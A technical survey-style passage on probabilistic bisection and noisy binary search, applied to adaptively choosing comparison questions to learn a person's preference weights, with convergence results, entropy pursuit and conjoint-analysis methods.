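In classic bisection, the learner starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and asks about the midpoint, 0.5. If the answer is "right", meaning that w lies above 0.5, the learner keeps the interval from 0.5 to 1 and asks about 0.75. If the next answer is "left", it keeps the interval from 0.5 to 0.75 and asks about 0.625. Each true answer halves the interval and so yields one bit, and ten true answers leave an interval 1/1,024 wide.

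Cutting the interval at its midpoint yields more information than cutting it at a random point, the version Bouthat (2026) studies in *Convergence Analysis of the Random Bisection Method*. By the formula for information gain, a random cut yields 0.72 bits on average when answers are error-free. When the flip rate ε is 0.15, a cut at a random point of the learner's belief yields 0.27 bits, compared with 0.39 for an even split.

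Classic bisection discards half of the remaining interval after each answer, so one wrong answer loses the target for good. Suppose a person with w = 0.4 picks the warmer holiday by mistake on the first question. The learner keeps the interval from 0.5 to 1, which does not contain 0.4. Every true answer from then on is "left", so the questions move through 0.75, 0.625, 0.563 and 0.531 towards 0.5 but never go below it. A long run of identical answers suggests an earlier mistake, but classic bisection cannot recover the half it discarded.

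At ε = 0.15, only 20% of ten-question searches contain no wrong answer. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson note in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding* that classic bisection with noisy answers fails almost surely, meaning that the chance of success falls to zero as the search goes on. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average distance between the estimate and the target levels off at about 0.085 as the learner asks more questions.

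An obvious fix is to repeat each question and take a majority vote. If the learner repeats a question until one side has five votes, the majority is wrong 0.56% of the time at ε = 0.15. Ten steps then take about 59 answers on average, and 5.5% of searches still discard the target. The fix also assumes that repeated answers are independent, which fails when people remember their first answer.

### Probabilistic bisection

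Probabilistic bisection never discards any part of the interval. The learner starts with a probability density over the interval, which may be uniform, and repeats three steps:

1. Ask about the median, the point with half the probability on each side.
2. If the answer is "right", multiply the density to the right of that point by 2(1 − ε) and the density to the left by 2ε. If the answer is "left", do the reverse.
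3. Find the new median.

These are the Bayesian multipliers for a balanced question, which equal 1.7 and 0.3 at ε = 0.15. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) points out that the method assigns probabilities directly to the target's location, so it doesn't need to model the whole response curve.

Suppose the first two answers are "right", then "left". The first question is at 0.500. After the answer "right", the density is 0.3 below 0.5 and 1.7 above it, so the lower half has a probability of 0.15. Reaching the median takes another 0.35 of probability from the upper half, and 0.35 ÷ 1.7 = 0.206, so the second question is at 0.706.

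After the answer "left", the density is 0.51 from 0 to 0.5, 2.89 from 0.5 to 0.706, and 0.51 from there to 1. The three pieces have probabilities of 0.255, 0.595 and 0.150. The median has 0.5 of the probability to its left, so it includes 0.245 from the middle piece. Since 0.245 ÷ 2.89 = 0.085, the third question is at 0.585. Classic bisection would have asked about 0.500, 0.750 and 0.625. The learner's second and third questions stay closer to 0.5 because it allows for the possibility that the first answer was wrong.

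That allowance lets the learner recover from a wrong answer. The table shows this for the person with w = 0.4, who answers the first question wrong and the rest correctly.

| Question | Classic bisection asks about | Answer | Probabilistic bisection asks about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | right (error) | 0.500 | right (error) |
| 2 | 0.750 | left | 0.706 | left |
| 3 | 0.625 | left | 0.585 | left |
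| 4 | 0.563 | left | 0.514 | left |
| 5 | 0.531 | left | 0.339 | right |
| 6 | 0.516 | left | 0.479 | left |

After three correct answers, the probabilistic learner crosses back over 0.5 and starts to close in on 0.4 from both sides.

A cycle can also be shown on the line. In the holiday example, A beats B when w > 1/3, B beats C when w > 2/3, and C beats A when w < 1/2. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, w would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/2. Classic bisection would never discover this conflict, because 1/2 lies outside its interval after the second answer, so it would not ask for a comparison of C and A.

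With a uniform prior and ε = 0.15, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.57 to the region above 2/3, 0.28 to the region between 1/3 and 1/2, and 0.15 to the rest. Each of the two likely regions contradicts one answer. The same cycle earlier left the three holidays tied as favourites, but here A is the favourite with probability 0.62, because the learner assumes from the start that the person likes both warmth and liveliness. The next question, at the median of 0.71, helps decide between the two likely regions.

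Noise makes the search longer. A balanced answer at ε = 0.15 yields 0.390 bits, so it takes about 26 of them to get the ten bits that classic bisection gets from ten true answers. Waeber and colleagues show a simulated run in which answers are correct 65% of the time. At that rate a balanced answer yields 0.066 bits, so ten bits take about 152 questions. In that run, the median was 0.200 after 20 answers, 0.361 after 30, 0.397 after 40, 0.369 after 50, 0.375 after 100 and 0.373 after 150.

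### Horstein's scheme for sending messages

Michael Horstein invented probabilistic bisection in 1963 to send messages over a noisy line. Lalitha, Khina and Javidi (2020) describe the setting in *Causal Posterior Matching and its Applications*. A message written as a string of binary digits is a point between 0 and 1. The sender sees every symbol as the receiver got it, so both can calculate the receiver's posterior. The sender then transmits which side of that posterior's median the message lies on.

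In preference learning, the person acts as the sender and the learner as the receiver. The person does not need to know the learner's posterior, because the question specifies the median.

Feedback of this kind cannot raise the capacity of the line, but Lalitha and colleagues note that it can greatly reduce both the chance of error and the complexity of the code. Ofer Shayevitz and Meir Feder rigorously proved that Horstein's scheme reaches capacity.

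### Searching a finite list

Many searches have a finite number of possible targets, such as 1,024 segments of the interval. In 1974 Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov adapted the method to a list of n points, asking about one of the two points on either side of the median. The expected number of questions needed to name the target with a probability of error δ, in the form that Gretta and Price give, is at most

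(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − ε)/ε)) / C,

where C is the capacity. For 1,024 points, ε = 0.15 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 43 questions. The first term alone gives the 26 questions from before. Most of the other 17 pay for confidence in the final answer.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański note in *Noisy (Binary) Searching* that the last term of this bound grows without limit as ε approaches zero, even though error-free search is the easiest case. Their own bound replaces the term with the constant 3. At ε = 0.15 their formula gives 44 questions, almost the same as the earlier bound. Both figures are well below the 59 answers that majority voting needs for a similar error rate.

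The 1974 paper was available only in Russian until recently, and computer scientists largely overlooked it. Michael Ben-Or and Avinatan Hassidim published essentially the same algorithm in 2008, but Dereniowski and colleagues found two serious gaps in Ben-Or and Hassidim's proof. One step sorted the questions by position and treated the answers in any stretch of the line as independent, even though the position of each question depends on earlier answers. For example, the rightmost question always received the answer "left", since a "right" would have pushed a later question further to the right.

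A finite list creates another problem, because the median usually falls between two points and no question splits the probability exactly in half. Dereniowski and colleagues choose at random between the two nearest points, with probabilities that make the split even on average, much as Burnashev and Zigangirov did. Gretta and Price ask about the nearest point but update as if they had asked about the exact median.

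Neither trick helps much once a single point holds most of the probability. If one point has a probability of 0.85, no question can split the list more evenly than 85/15, and the gain is at most 0.21 bits. The last questions in a search over a finite list therefore go to confirming the leading candidate. By the formulas above, cutting the probability of error from 5% to 0.1% adds about 14 questions.

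### Why falling entropy does not guarantee a close estimate

Jedynak and colleagues proved that always asking a balanced question reduces the expected entropy as fast as possible. This does not prove that the learner's estimate approaches the target, because entropy measures how thinly probability is spread but not how far apart the likely places are. A belief with two narrow peaks at opposite ends of the interval can have very low entropy.

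Jedynak and colleagues give two optimal policies that illustrate the gap. One is probabilistic bisection. The other, which they call the dyadic policy, uses a list of questions fixed in advance. With a uniform prior, each question is about one binary digit of the target. The first question is whether the target lies in the upper half, and the second is whether it lies in the second or fourth quarter.

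All these questions are balanced, so at ε = 0.15 both policies gain 0.390 bits per answer. But the dyadic policy tests each digit only once, so even after a thousand questions there is still a 15% chance that the target is in the other half of the interval. Probabilistic bisection avoids this because its questions return to 0.5 whenever the evidence for the first answer weakens. A learner that uses two-way comparisons of holidays cannot follow the dyadic policy, since a comparison can only test whether w is above a threshold.

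### Proofs that the median converges

For decades there was little theory about how quickly the median approaches the target. In a 2008 survey, Rui Castro and Robert Nowak wrote that the method seemed to work extremely well in practice but was hard to analyse.

Waeber and colleagues gave the first such guarantee in 2013. They assumed that every answer is correct with the same known probability and that the learner always asks about the median. The expected distance between the median and the target after n questions is then at most a constant times e⁻ʳⁿ, for some positive rate r. This is called geometric or exponential convergence, in which the bound on the error halves each time the learner asks a fixed number of extra questions. The expectation averages over the noise and over targets drawn from the learner's prior.

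Part of the analysis rests on a simple fact about the true target. At most points the density rises and falls in a complicated way that depends on where the questions land. At the target, each answer multiplies the density by 2(1 − ε) if it is correct and by 2ε if it is not, wherever the median happens to be. At ε = 0.15, its logarithm to base 2 therefore rises by an average of

0.85 × log₂ 1.7 + 0.15 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.390

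per answer, which is exactly the capacity. After 26 answers the density at the target has typically grown about 1,100-fold. The same is true of the dyadic policy, so the hard part of the proof is to show that the probability far from the target dies away.

The same calculation shows the effect of assuming the wrong flip rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.15. If the learner assumes 0.25, the density at the target grows by 0.347 bits per answer, about a tenth less than with the correct rate. If it assumes 0.05, the growth is 0.289 bits, about a quarter less. If it assumes 0.01, the density at the target shrinks slightly on average, because each wrong answer lowers it by more than several right answers raise it. A learner that is unsure of the flip rate should therefore guess high.

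Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) proved in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* that the median converges geometrically to a fixed target with probability one, without averaging over the prior. Their proof requires the learner to update as though answers were less accurate than they are, so it covers a learner that overestimates the flip rate but not one that underestimates it.

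For any distance *a*, they bound the time after which the median never again falls more than *a* below the target, and they similarly bound the time after which it never again rises more than *a* above it. The bound grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*a*. Halving *a* therefore adds a fixed number of questions to the bound, which means that convergence is geometric.

Their method also handles questions whose error rates rise near the target. It repeats each question until the evidence is strong enough, but needs more repeats as the search nears the target. In *The Root Finding Problem Revisited*, Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025) prove that a related method converges exponentially when the underlying function jumps at the target.

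*Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also proves a geometric rate. Its abstract says the convergence rate had long been unclear. That overstates the gap, since the 2013 theorem already gave a geometric rate for the expected error of the same algorithm.

The main difference between the 2013 and 2026 results is that the earlier proof tracks the learner's beliefs and the later one tracks the questions themselves. The later proof shows that the questions oscillate around the target while steadily drawing closer, as they do in the simulated run above, which swung from 0.200 to 0.397 before settling near 0.37. A large swing late in a search therefore need not mean that the method has failed.

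The 2026 abstract also calls the rate optimal because it matches classic binary search with error-free answers. Both errors shrink geometrically, but error-free search is faster. It gains one bit per answer, while no method can gain more than 0.390 bits per answer at ε = 0.15. Gretta and Price more precisely describe the 2013 rate as ideal up to constant factors. Those constants can be poor. According to Lalitha and colleagues, the bound of Waeber and colleagues becomes trivial when the message is sent at a rate far below capacity, which corresponds to a learner that asks many more questions than its desired precision requires.

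### Bisection when one answer is more reliable

Asking about the median is best only when the noise is symmetric. If one answer is more reliable than the other, the best point on a line to ask about is the one that divides the probability in the proportions that achieve the channel's capacity. Gretta and Price prove that this version of bisection finds its target in about log₂ n / C questions, where C is the capacity of the asymmetric channel, and that no method can do substantially better when the list is long.

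They study a more general search than the one for a person's weights. Given a row of coins, each more likely to land heads than the last, the aim is to find where the chance of heads crosses a chosen level. A travel company might look for the price at which 90% of customers would turn an offer down. Each customer's reply is a coin toss, and the chance of a refusal rises with the price.

For a small gap g between a coin's chance of heads and the target level τ, the capacity is about g² / (2τ(1 − τ) ln 2). A search for the 90% level therefore takes about 36% as many questions as a search for the 50% level with the same gap. Replies are more predictable near 90%, so a small change in the chance is easier to notice.

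In their simulations with a gap of 0.1, for lists of at least 1,000 entries, the method needed fewer questions than repeating each question and taking a vote. For a list of a billion, it needed 2.3 times fewer. Two earlier algorithms by Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg did worse than voting in the same tests because of their large constants, although their theoretical guarantees grow more slowly with n.

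### Bisecting a set of hypotheses

Nowak's generalised binary search extends bisection from a line to any finite list of hypotheses, provided that each one predicts an answer to every question. The learner gives each hypothesis a weight and asks the question that splits the total weight most evenly between the two answers. It then lowers the weights of the hypotheses that disagree with the answer it receives. This is probabilistic bisection on a finite list when the hypotheses are thresholds on a line, and it is the learner from the earlier sections when they are orderings of holidays.

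On a line, a nearly balanced question always exists unless one hypothesis dominates. Moving the question past one point transfers only that point's weight from one side to the other, so the best split is within half the largest weight of 50/50. Without this structure, a balanced question may not exist. In the earlier example from Golovin and colleagues, each test singles out one possibility, so all of them are badly unbalanced from the start.

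Pallone and colleagues write that Nowak proved, for rankings, that the probability that the learner has the wrong ranking falls exponentially with the number of questions, and that the method is within a constant factor of the best possible. They object that the bound is multiplied by a factor that grows with the square of the number of alternatives, and that the running time is proportional to the number of rankings the model allows.

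The second objection is more serious. Going from 10 alternatives to 100 multiplies the bound by 100, but the bound falls exponentially with the number of questions, so a fixed number of extra questions makes up for the increase. The number of rankings, however, grows much faster, which is one reason Pallone and colleagues use continuous weights instead.

### Bisecting with hyperplanes

On a line, the learner balances a question by moving the cut along the line. In the space of weights, every cut passes through the origin, so the learner rotates the cut instead. As the argument for even splits showed, a balanced position always exists if the posterior is smooth and the learner can construct its own alternatives.

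Smooth here means that no single point or hyperplane has positive probability. Without this condition, a balanced question may not exist. If a learner starts out 60% sure that the person has exactly the average customer's weights, every hyperplane that misses that point leaves at least 60% of the probability on one side, and no question is balanced.

The split depends only on the direction of the difference between the two alternatives, not its size. Two holidays that nobody could tell apart could therefore split the beliefs as well as two very different ones, which is harmless only if the error rate is the same for close calls.

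Some uneven splits are impossible because neither share of a two-way question can exceed 1 − δ, where δ is the smallest share that any hyperplane through the origin can cut off. Pallone and colleagues call δ the halfspace depth of the origin, after a measure that the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1975.

With three or more options, the largest share must be strictly below 1 − δ, because the region where one option beats two or more others is normally smaller than half the space.

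Under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction, the origin has depth one half and the first question can only split the probability evenly. But after one answer at ε = 0.15, 85% of the posterior probability lies on one side of the first hyperplane, and the depth of the origin falls to 0.15. The learner can then choose any split from even to 85/15. Turning the first hyperplane by 47 degrees gives a split of 2/3 to 1/3, and turning it by 90 degrees gives an even split.

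Knowing the signs of the weights removes the limit. If we know the person likes both warmth and liveliness, a holiday that is both warmer and livelier is better for every possible θ. Some hyperplane then has all the probability on one side, so the depth of the origin is zero and every uneven split is available from the first question.

### Many balanced questions and no single median

When the target lies on a line and the posterior is smooth and positive everywhere, exactly one question is balanced, and the point it asks about is also the learner's estimate of the target. Neither is true with more than one feature.

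Suppose there are three features, warmth, liveliness and cheapness, and the person likes all three. The weights sum to one, so the possible preferences form a triangle. Each corner represents a person who cares about only one feature. Each comparison draws a straight line across the triangle. If the prior is uniform, a question is balanced whenever its line halves the area.

Many lines split the learner's beliefs in half. One runs from the cheapness corner to the middle of the opposite side, and corresponds to asking whether warmth matters more to the person than liveliness. Another runs parallel to a side, and corresponds to asking whether warmth has more than 29.3% of the weight. Both questions yield 0.390 bits at ε = 0.15, because the gain depends only on the split and the noise. But the answer to the second question shifts the learner's beliefs about cheapness, while the answer to the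 first, by symmetry, leaves them unchanged.

The triangle also has no point that works like a median, with every line through it halving the area. The centroid comes closest, but a line through it parallel to one side divides the area into 4/9 and 5/9. The learner therefore cannot choose its next question just by finding a middle point to cut through, and must also choose the direction of the cut.

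A learner can choose its questions badly even when every one is perfectly balanced. Suppose it spends all 26 questions on the trade-off between warmth and liveliness, always asking about holidays with the same price. By continuity, it can find a balanced question every time. The entropy falls by ten bits, as fast as the theory allows, and the learner ends up knowing the ratio of the two weights to roughly one part in a thousand, but almost nothing about how much the person cares about price. If it divided the questions equally between two independent trade-offs, it would learn each one to about one part in thirty, which is far more useful for predicting choices between holidays with different prices.

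Jedynak and colleagues note that a policy for searching a plane can minimise the total entropy by learning one coordinate of the target and ignoring the other. They therefore measure the entropy of each coordinate separately and require both to be small. They show that a simple modification of the dyadic policy is asymptotically optimal for this goal, meaning that any loss relative to the best policy becomes negligible over a long search. A survey designer could apply the same idea by tracking the uncertainty about each weight and, among balanced questions, preferring one that bears on the most uncertain weight.

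The theorems about convergence are harder to extend than the ones about entropy. Frazier and colleagues leave open whether probabilistic bisection can succeed in searches with more than one dimension. Grossglauser (2023) proves that a search over items with several features converges exponentially fast when a person looking for one item gives noisy answers about which of two others is closer to it. The proof relies both on balanced cuts and on the algorithm's ability to backtrack when an error has led its beliefs away from the region that contains the target.

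## Choosing each question from the alternatives at hand

A learner that can invent alternatives can always construct a balanced question, but a travel company with a fixed list of holidays must search the list for the pair whose split is closest to even. With many features and several past answers, no simple formula gives a pair's split, so the learner estimates it by simulation.

### The working loop

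If repeated questions suggest that a person's contradictions are symmetric noise, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a prior for θ, such as a bell-shaped distribution fitted to earlier customers, and estimate the flip rate ε from repeated questions.
2. Draw about 1,000 weight vectors from the current posterior.
3. Pick a set of candidate alternatives. For each pair x and y in the set, count the samples in which θ·x is larger than θ·y. Their share estimates the question's split.
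4. Ask about the pair whose share is closest to 50%. With three or more options per question, ask about the group whose shares are closest to equal.
5. Multiply the probability of every θ that agrees with the answer by 1 − ε and the probability of every other θ by ε, then rescale.
6. Stop if the expected error on new questions is low enough, or if the person has run out of patience. Otherwise return to step 2.

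The learner uses the same samples to evaluate every candidate question. With 15 alternatives, it calculates 15,000 utilities once and then only compares stored numbers for each of the 105 pairs.

### Drawing samples from the posterior

For step 2, Pallone and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, which draws each new point from a random line through the current one. The hyperplanes of k past questions cut the line into at most k + 1 segments. A segment whose points contradict c answers has a weight equal to its prior probability along the line times

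εᶜ(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ᶜ.

The sampler picks a segment with probability proportional to its weight, draws a point from the prior restricted to that segment, and repeats from that point.

Suppose the weights for warmth and liveliness have independent standard normal priors, and the person has chosen holiday A over B once. That answer is consistent with every θ for which 2θ₁ > θ₂. If the sampler is at (1, 0) and moves vertically, its next point is (1, t) for some t, and its path crosses the hyperplane at t = 2. The prior puts 97.7% of the probability below that crossing and 2.3% above. With ε = 0.15, the weights are 0.977 × 0.85 and 0.023 × 0.15, so the next point lies below the crossing 99.6% of the time.

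Each move changes θ along only one line, so successive points are similar, and 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. The problem gets worse when the posterior becomes long and thin, because most random directions then cross its narrow width, so the moves are small. A simple precaution is to run the sampler longer and keep only, for example, every twentieth point.

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) avoids the random walk. It draws a fixed set of weight vectors, called particles, from the prior and multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that particle gives to the new answer. A few particles soon hold most of the weight. When the effective number of particles falls below half the original number, the method draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights. This is fast, but redrawing only copies existing particles. At ε = 0.15, a balanced answer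 multiplies the effective number by about 0.67, so after ten answers about unrelated trade-offs, 1,000 particles are equivalent to about 19. A learner that uses particles for a long questionnaire therefore needs a very large initial set or a few hit-and-run moves after each redraw.

### How precise the splits need to be

If a question's true split is 50/50, the estimate from 1,000 independent samples has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. This is more than precise enough, because at ε = 0.15 a 55/45 question yields 0.387 bits, less than 1% below the 0.390 bits from a 50/50 question.

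Choosing the most balanced of many candidate questions introduces a small bias, because some estimates fall near 50% partly by chance. The chosen question's true split is still rarely more than about 3 points from even, which reduces the gain by less than half a percent. Even 100 independent samples, with a standard error of 5 points, would usually be enough for choosing questions.

A shortage of good candidates is a more serious problem. Early on, the splits of random pairs vary widely. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the most balanced of 105 pairs would typically be within half a percentage point of an even split. Later, the learner can predict most choices, and perhaps only a few of the 105 pairs are still uncertain. It then has to search more alternatives to find a balanced question.

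Candidate questions may also differ in how much time and effort they take to answer, in which case Burnat ranks them by information gain per unit of time and effort. His method chooses between comparisons and a slower kind of question, in which the person adjusts one feature until two options are equally attractive. He cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort than comparisons. With simulated decision-makers, comparisons made up 80% of the preference questions on an easy benchmark, while the share of adjustments rose to 35% on a hard one.

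### Entropy pursuit and the knowledge gradient

Pallone and colleagues call the rule in step 4 entropy pursuit, because it reduces the entropy of the posterior as fast as possible. A travel company wants to reduce entropy only as a way to predict choices, so the researchers also measure misclassification error, the probability that the learner wrongly predicts the model-consistent answer to a randomly chosen test question.

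The knowledge-gradient policy reduces this error directly. For each candidate question, it calculates the posterior that each possible answer would produce, and from these the expected error on the test questions. It then selects the candidate with the lowest expected error. Like entropy pursuit, it accounts for the effect of only the next question.

Pallone and colleagues compared the two policies on 13,108 condensed-matter physics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2014. A topic model turned each paper into a short list of numbers, and the simulated reader's θ was drawn from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to a sample of the papers. They reasoned that authors are also readers, so readers' interests should resemble what authors write about, but they accept that this would not hold for most products. The papers form about 86 million pairs, too many to check, so at each step both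 policies drew a random subset of 15 papers and chose the best question within it. The main simulation used α = 0.7, and every result is an average over 100 runs.

Each policy did better on its own measure, but the differences were small, even when the researchers varied the noise and the strength of the prior. The estimates were accurate to about 0.007 for misclassification error and 0.06 bits for entropy.

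Entropy pursuit needs much less computation than the knowledge gradient. With 15 papers, entropy pursuit evaluates 105 pairs, while the knowledge gradient evaluates every pair against every test pair, which takes 105 × 105, or 11,025, calculations. With about the same amount of computation, entropy pursuit could search all 11,026 pairs from a subset of 149 papers. Pallone and colleagues expect it would then be more accurate than the knowledge gradient, but they did not run that comparison.

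The simulation favours entropy pursuit because the candidate questions and the test questions come from the same collection. Features that matter in the test therefore also vary among the candidates, and a learner is unlikely to neglect them for long. The simulated readers also followed the symmetric channel exactly, with a noise level that the learner knew. The results therefore support entropy pursuit when the model is right, but they do not show how well either policy performs with real people.

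### Why three options often lose to two

A third option always raises the channel capacity for a fixed α, but in the simulations three-way questions reduced misclassification error faster than two-way questions only when noise and prior knowledge were both low. Two-way questions did better with high noise or a strong prior, and with high noise the learner gained nothing useful from three-way questions.

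Pallone and colleagues report this pattern without deriving it, but a small calculation shows how it can arise. A learner with two features and no prior knowledge treats every direction of θ as equally likely, so it starts by getting half of all two-way test questions wrong. One two-way answer lowers this error by α/4, and one three-way answer lowers it by α/3. At α = 0.7, the error falls to 32.5% after a two-way answer and to 26.7% after a three-way answer, so the third option helps.

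Suppose the learner already knows that the person's weight for warmth lies in a short interval and is equally likely to be anywhere within it. The test questions ask which side of a random point in the interval the weight lies on, and the initial error is 25%. A two-way question cuts the interval in half, and a three-way question between a hot, a mild and a cool holiday cuts it into thirds. If the person picks the mild holiday, the learner becomes more certain that the weight lies in the middle third. But its best guess was already the middle, so none of its predictions change. The answer lowers entropy, but it reduces the number of wrong predictions only if later answers build on it.

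At α = 0.7 the three-way question still has the lower expected error here, 15.3% against 17.8% for the two-way question. The two are equal at α = 0.2, and below that the two-way question is better, even though the three-way question gives nearly twice as much information. When answers are very noisy, a single reply shifts the best guess only slightly, and the reply "mild" does not shift it at all.

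These figures assume the same α for two-way and three-way questions, but a third option may cause more mistakes. In this example, a three-way question matches a two-way one at α = 0.7 only if people still name their true favourite at least 72% of the time. Matching it in information gain requires 69%. Pallone and colleagues conclude that two-way questions are robust and reliable.

### What entropy leaves out

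Entropy can fall while one direction of θ stays uncertain, as it did for the learner that asked 26 balanced questions without ever varying the price. That uncertainty shows up in the misclassification error. If price decides a third of the test questions and the learner can only guess at those, its error cannot fall below about 17%, however low the entropy.

Pallone and colleagues prove one link between the two measures, using a standard result called Fano's inequality. Suppose a test question has n options and the learner's initial uncertainty about its answer is H bits. After k questions at channel capacity C, the misclassification error is at least

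(H − kC − 1) / log₂ n.

The inequality shows that a learner must reduce entropy to reduce error, but not that reducing entropy is enough. It is also very loose, because its derivation treats every bit learned about θ as a bit learned about the test question, when much of that information concerns other trade-offs. With two options, as in all the simulations' test questions, H cannot exceed 1 bit, so the bound is never above zero. With ten equally likely options and ε = 0.15, the bound is 58% after one question, 11% after five, and below zero after six.

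### When to stop

Given these results, a better stopping rule than a target entropy is to estimate misclassification error from the posterior samples and stop when it is low enough. The learner draws random pairs from the catalogue and finds the share of samples that favour each option. If the shares for a pair are 80% and 20%, the learner predicts the majority choice, with an estimated 20% chance of being wrong. Averaging this chance over the pairs gives the error estimate. This needs only counting and takes much less computation than the knowledge gradient, because the learner does it once per step, not once per candidate question.

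The estimate concerns model-consistent answers, which nobody observes. If the error is 10% and the flip rate is 0.15, the prediction matches the person's actual answer with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%. A researcher can check this with a few held-out questions per person. Ten questions have a standard error of 13 points, which is too large to judge one person, but pooling 260 questions from 26 people reduces it to under 3. Accuracy well below 78% would mean that the noise is higher than assumed or that the utility function is wrong.

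A learner that only has to recommend one alternative doesn't need to predict every choice. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, designed a stopping rule for this case. People state how many times better one alternative is than another, with some random error. After each answer, the method identifies the current leader and adds up, over all its rivals, the posterior probability that the rival is better by more than a chosen margin. This sum is an upper bound on the probability that the leader is worse than the best alternative by more than the margin. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend stopping when the sum falls to 10% for a margin of 5%, or after 2n additional questions for n alternatives.

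If the Bayesian model is correct, checking such a rule after every answer does not create false confidence, even though repeated checks give the learner more chances to see a favourable result. The person's preferences affect which questions the learner asks and when it stops only through their answers, which the posterior already takes into account.

In simulations with 11 and 15 alternatives, the rule saved 11–36% of the additional questions. Between 28% and 70% of runs met the 10% criterion, and the rest ran to the limit. Among the runs that met it, at most 9.5% lost more than the margin, close to the guaranteed 10%. This share rose to about 17% when Calvo Pascual and Mazurek used a prior that underestimated the noise, so the guarantee depends on the noise model. This is another reason to guess high when the flip rate is uncertain.

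In the same simulations, results depended on the goal used to choose each question. With 15 alternatives and the highest noise, a design that minimised uncertainty about all the values together found the best alternative in 47.9% of runs after 30 comparisons. A rule that kept comparing the current leader with its strongest untested rival found the best alternative in 56.0%.

### Polyhedral and ellipsoidal methods

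Market researchers developed faster ways to choose questions for adaptive conjoint analysis, a family of methods that infer the value of product features from choices between product profiles. The polyhedral method, which Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester introduced in the early 2000s, is a form of elimination. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the method finds the analytic centre of the region of feature values not yet ruled out, which is the point that maximises the product of its distances from the region's faces. It then encloses the region in an ellipsoid and asks a question whose hyperplane passes through the centre, roughly at right angles to the ellipsoid's longest axis.

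The cut through the centre splits the probability roughly evenly under a uniform prior. The direction of the cut is a useful addition to entropy pursuit, because it targets the combination of weights that is most uncertain. Like other forms of elimination, the method assumes error-free answers. Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair loosened this assumption in 2013 by allowing a limited number of past answers to be wrong. With a limit of one, the cyclic answers about the three holidays would rule out three orderings and leave the three that are more likely under the symmetric channel.

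Ellipsoidal methods, such as the one by Denis Sauré and Juan Pablo Vielma (2019), replace the region with a probability distribution whose credible region is an ellipsoid. They choose questions that shrink the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the ellipsoid's volume. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on that determinant, so these methods have nearly the same goal as entropy pursuit and can also leave a long, thin region.

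The coordinate-wise method of Wei and colleagues controls the length of the region instead. It finds the smallest ball that encloses the region and cuts through the ball's centre with one hyperplane per dimension, all at right angles to one another. It then solves a system of linear equations to construct a question for each cut. After a full round in n dimensions, the remaining weights lie in one corner of the ball, and for n of two or more that corner fits inside a ball √(1 − 1/n) times as wide. With six features and weights that sum to one, n is 5, so a round of five questions reduces the width to at most 89% of what it was. By this argument, it takes seven rounds, or 35 questions, to guarantee that the width halves. This worst-case rate is slow, but it holds in every direction. In their experiments, the method converged about as fast as the standard polyhedral method.

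### Cutting planes for heart transplant policy

Zilberstein and colleagues found that questions that cut through the analytic centre of the region of possible weight vectors work well at first, but progress can stall before the region is small in every direction. Their method therefore asks up to 30 of these questions and then switches to sieving. It covers the region with a fine grid, asks the person to sort a random selection of outcomes, and uses the order to eliminate grid points that cannot be the best. Among outcome profiles of length one, the profile with the highest utility points in the same direction as the person's weight vector, so searching for the best outcome is also a search for the weights.

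With six features and error-free simulated answers, cutting planes alone needed up to about 50 questions, and sieving alone needed more than 100 for high accuracy. The combined method needed fewer than either, while random questions failed to reach the target within 250. Zilberstein and colleagues then added noise by shifting the utility difference in each comparison by a random amount. A binary search on each weight had been about as fast as the combined method when answers were error-free, but with noise the combined method had 30% less error.

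In the study with real people, the method stopped when it had located the weights to within 0.05, which took between 17 and 74 questions per participant. This criterion guarantees accuracy only if a participant's answers are nearly consistent with one weight vector. At this precision the grid contains millions of points, so identifying one takes at least 20 bits. Participants answered 40 two-way questions on average, which could supply at most 15.6 bits if people reversed 15% of their answers. The fitted weights mispredicted about a quarter of the held-out answers, so many participants were probably less consistent than the guarantee requires, or the weighted sum described them imperfectly. Estimating misclassification error under a noise model would have given a better-justified reason to stop.

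### Balanced questions under a Bradley–Terry model

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, tested a similar loop on items without features. When teachers rank essays by comparing pairs, for example, they have no list of numbers describing each essay, so the learner estimates a separate strength for each one. The researchers simulated 5 to 25 items with different numbers of comparisons and levels of noise, running each combination 50 times. They compared random choice with several adaptive rules. One chooses the pair whose result is most uncertain, and another chooses the pair that would best separate the estimated strengths after one more question.

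Asking about the most balanced pairs gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise, the rule based on separation ranked the items better, but the balanced rule still better estimated the uncertainty in each item's rank. At moderate noise, the worst of the adaptive rules was the one based on the entropy of the ranks one question ahead. Choosing balanced pairs is therefore a strong default even when errors depend on the gap between items, although the split alone then no longer determines the information gain.

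Always choosing the most balanced pair concentrates the questions on fewer pairs. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the questions covered only 49% of the possible pairs. This breaks a condition of the researchers' convergence proof, which requires the learner to keep returning to every pair. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time raised the coverage to 72%, but the final ranking was as good or slightly better without the random questions.

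They also replaced a share of the answers with coin tosses, which is how the symmetric channel describes indecision. With ten items, 100 comparisons and moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers left the median ranking error unchanged at 0.044, or two of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. The error changes in steps of one pair, so a small loss of accuracy might not show, and 100 comparisons of ten items leave plenty of room for correct answers to outweigh mistakes. At the highest noise level, the balanced rule kept the error to a tenth of the pairs or less only when no more than 20% of the answers were coin tosses.

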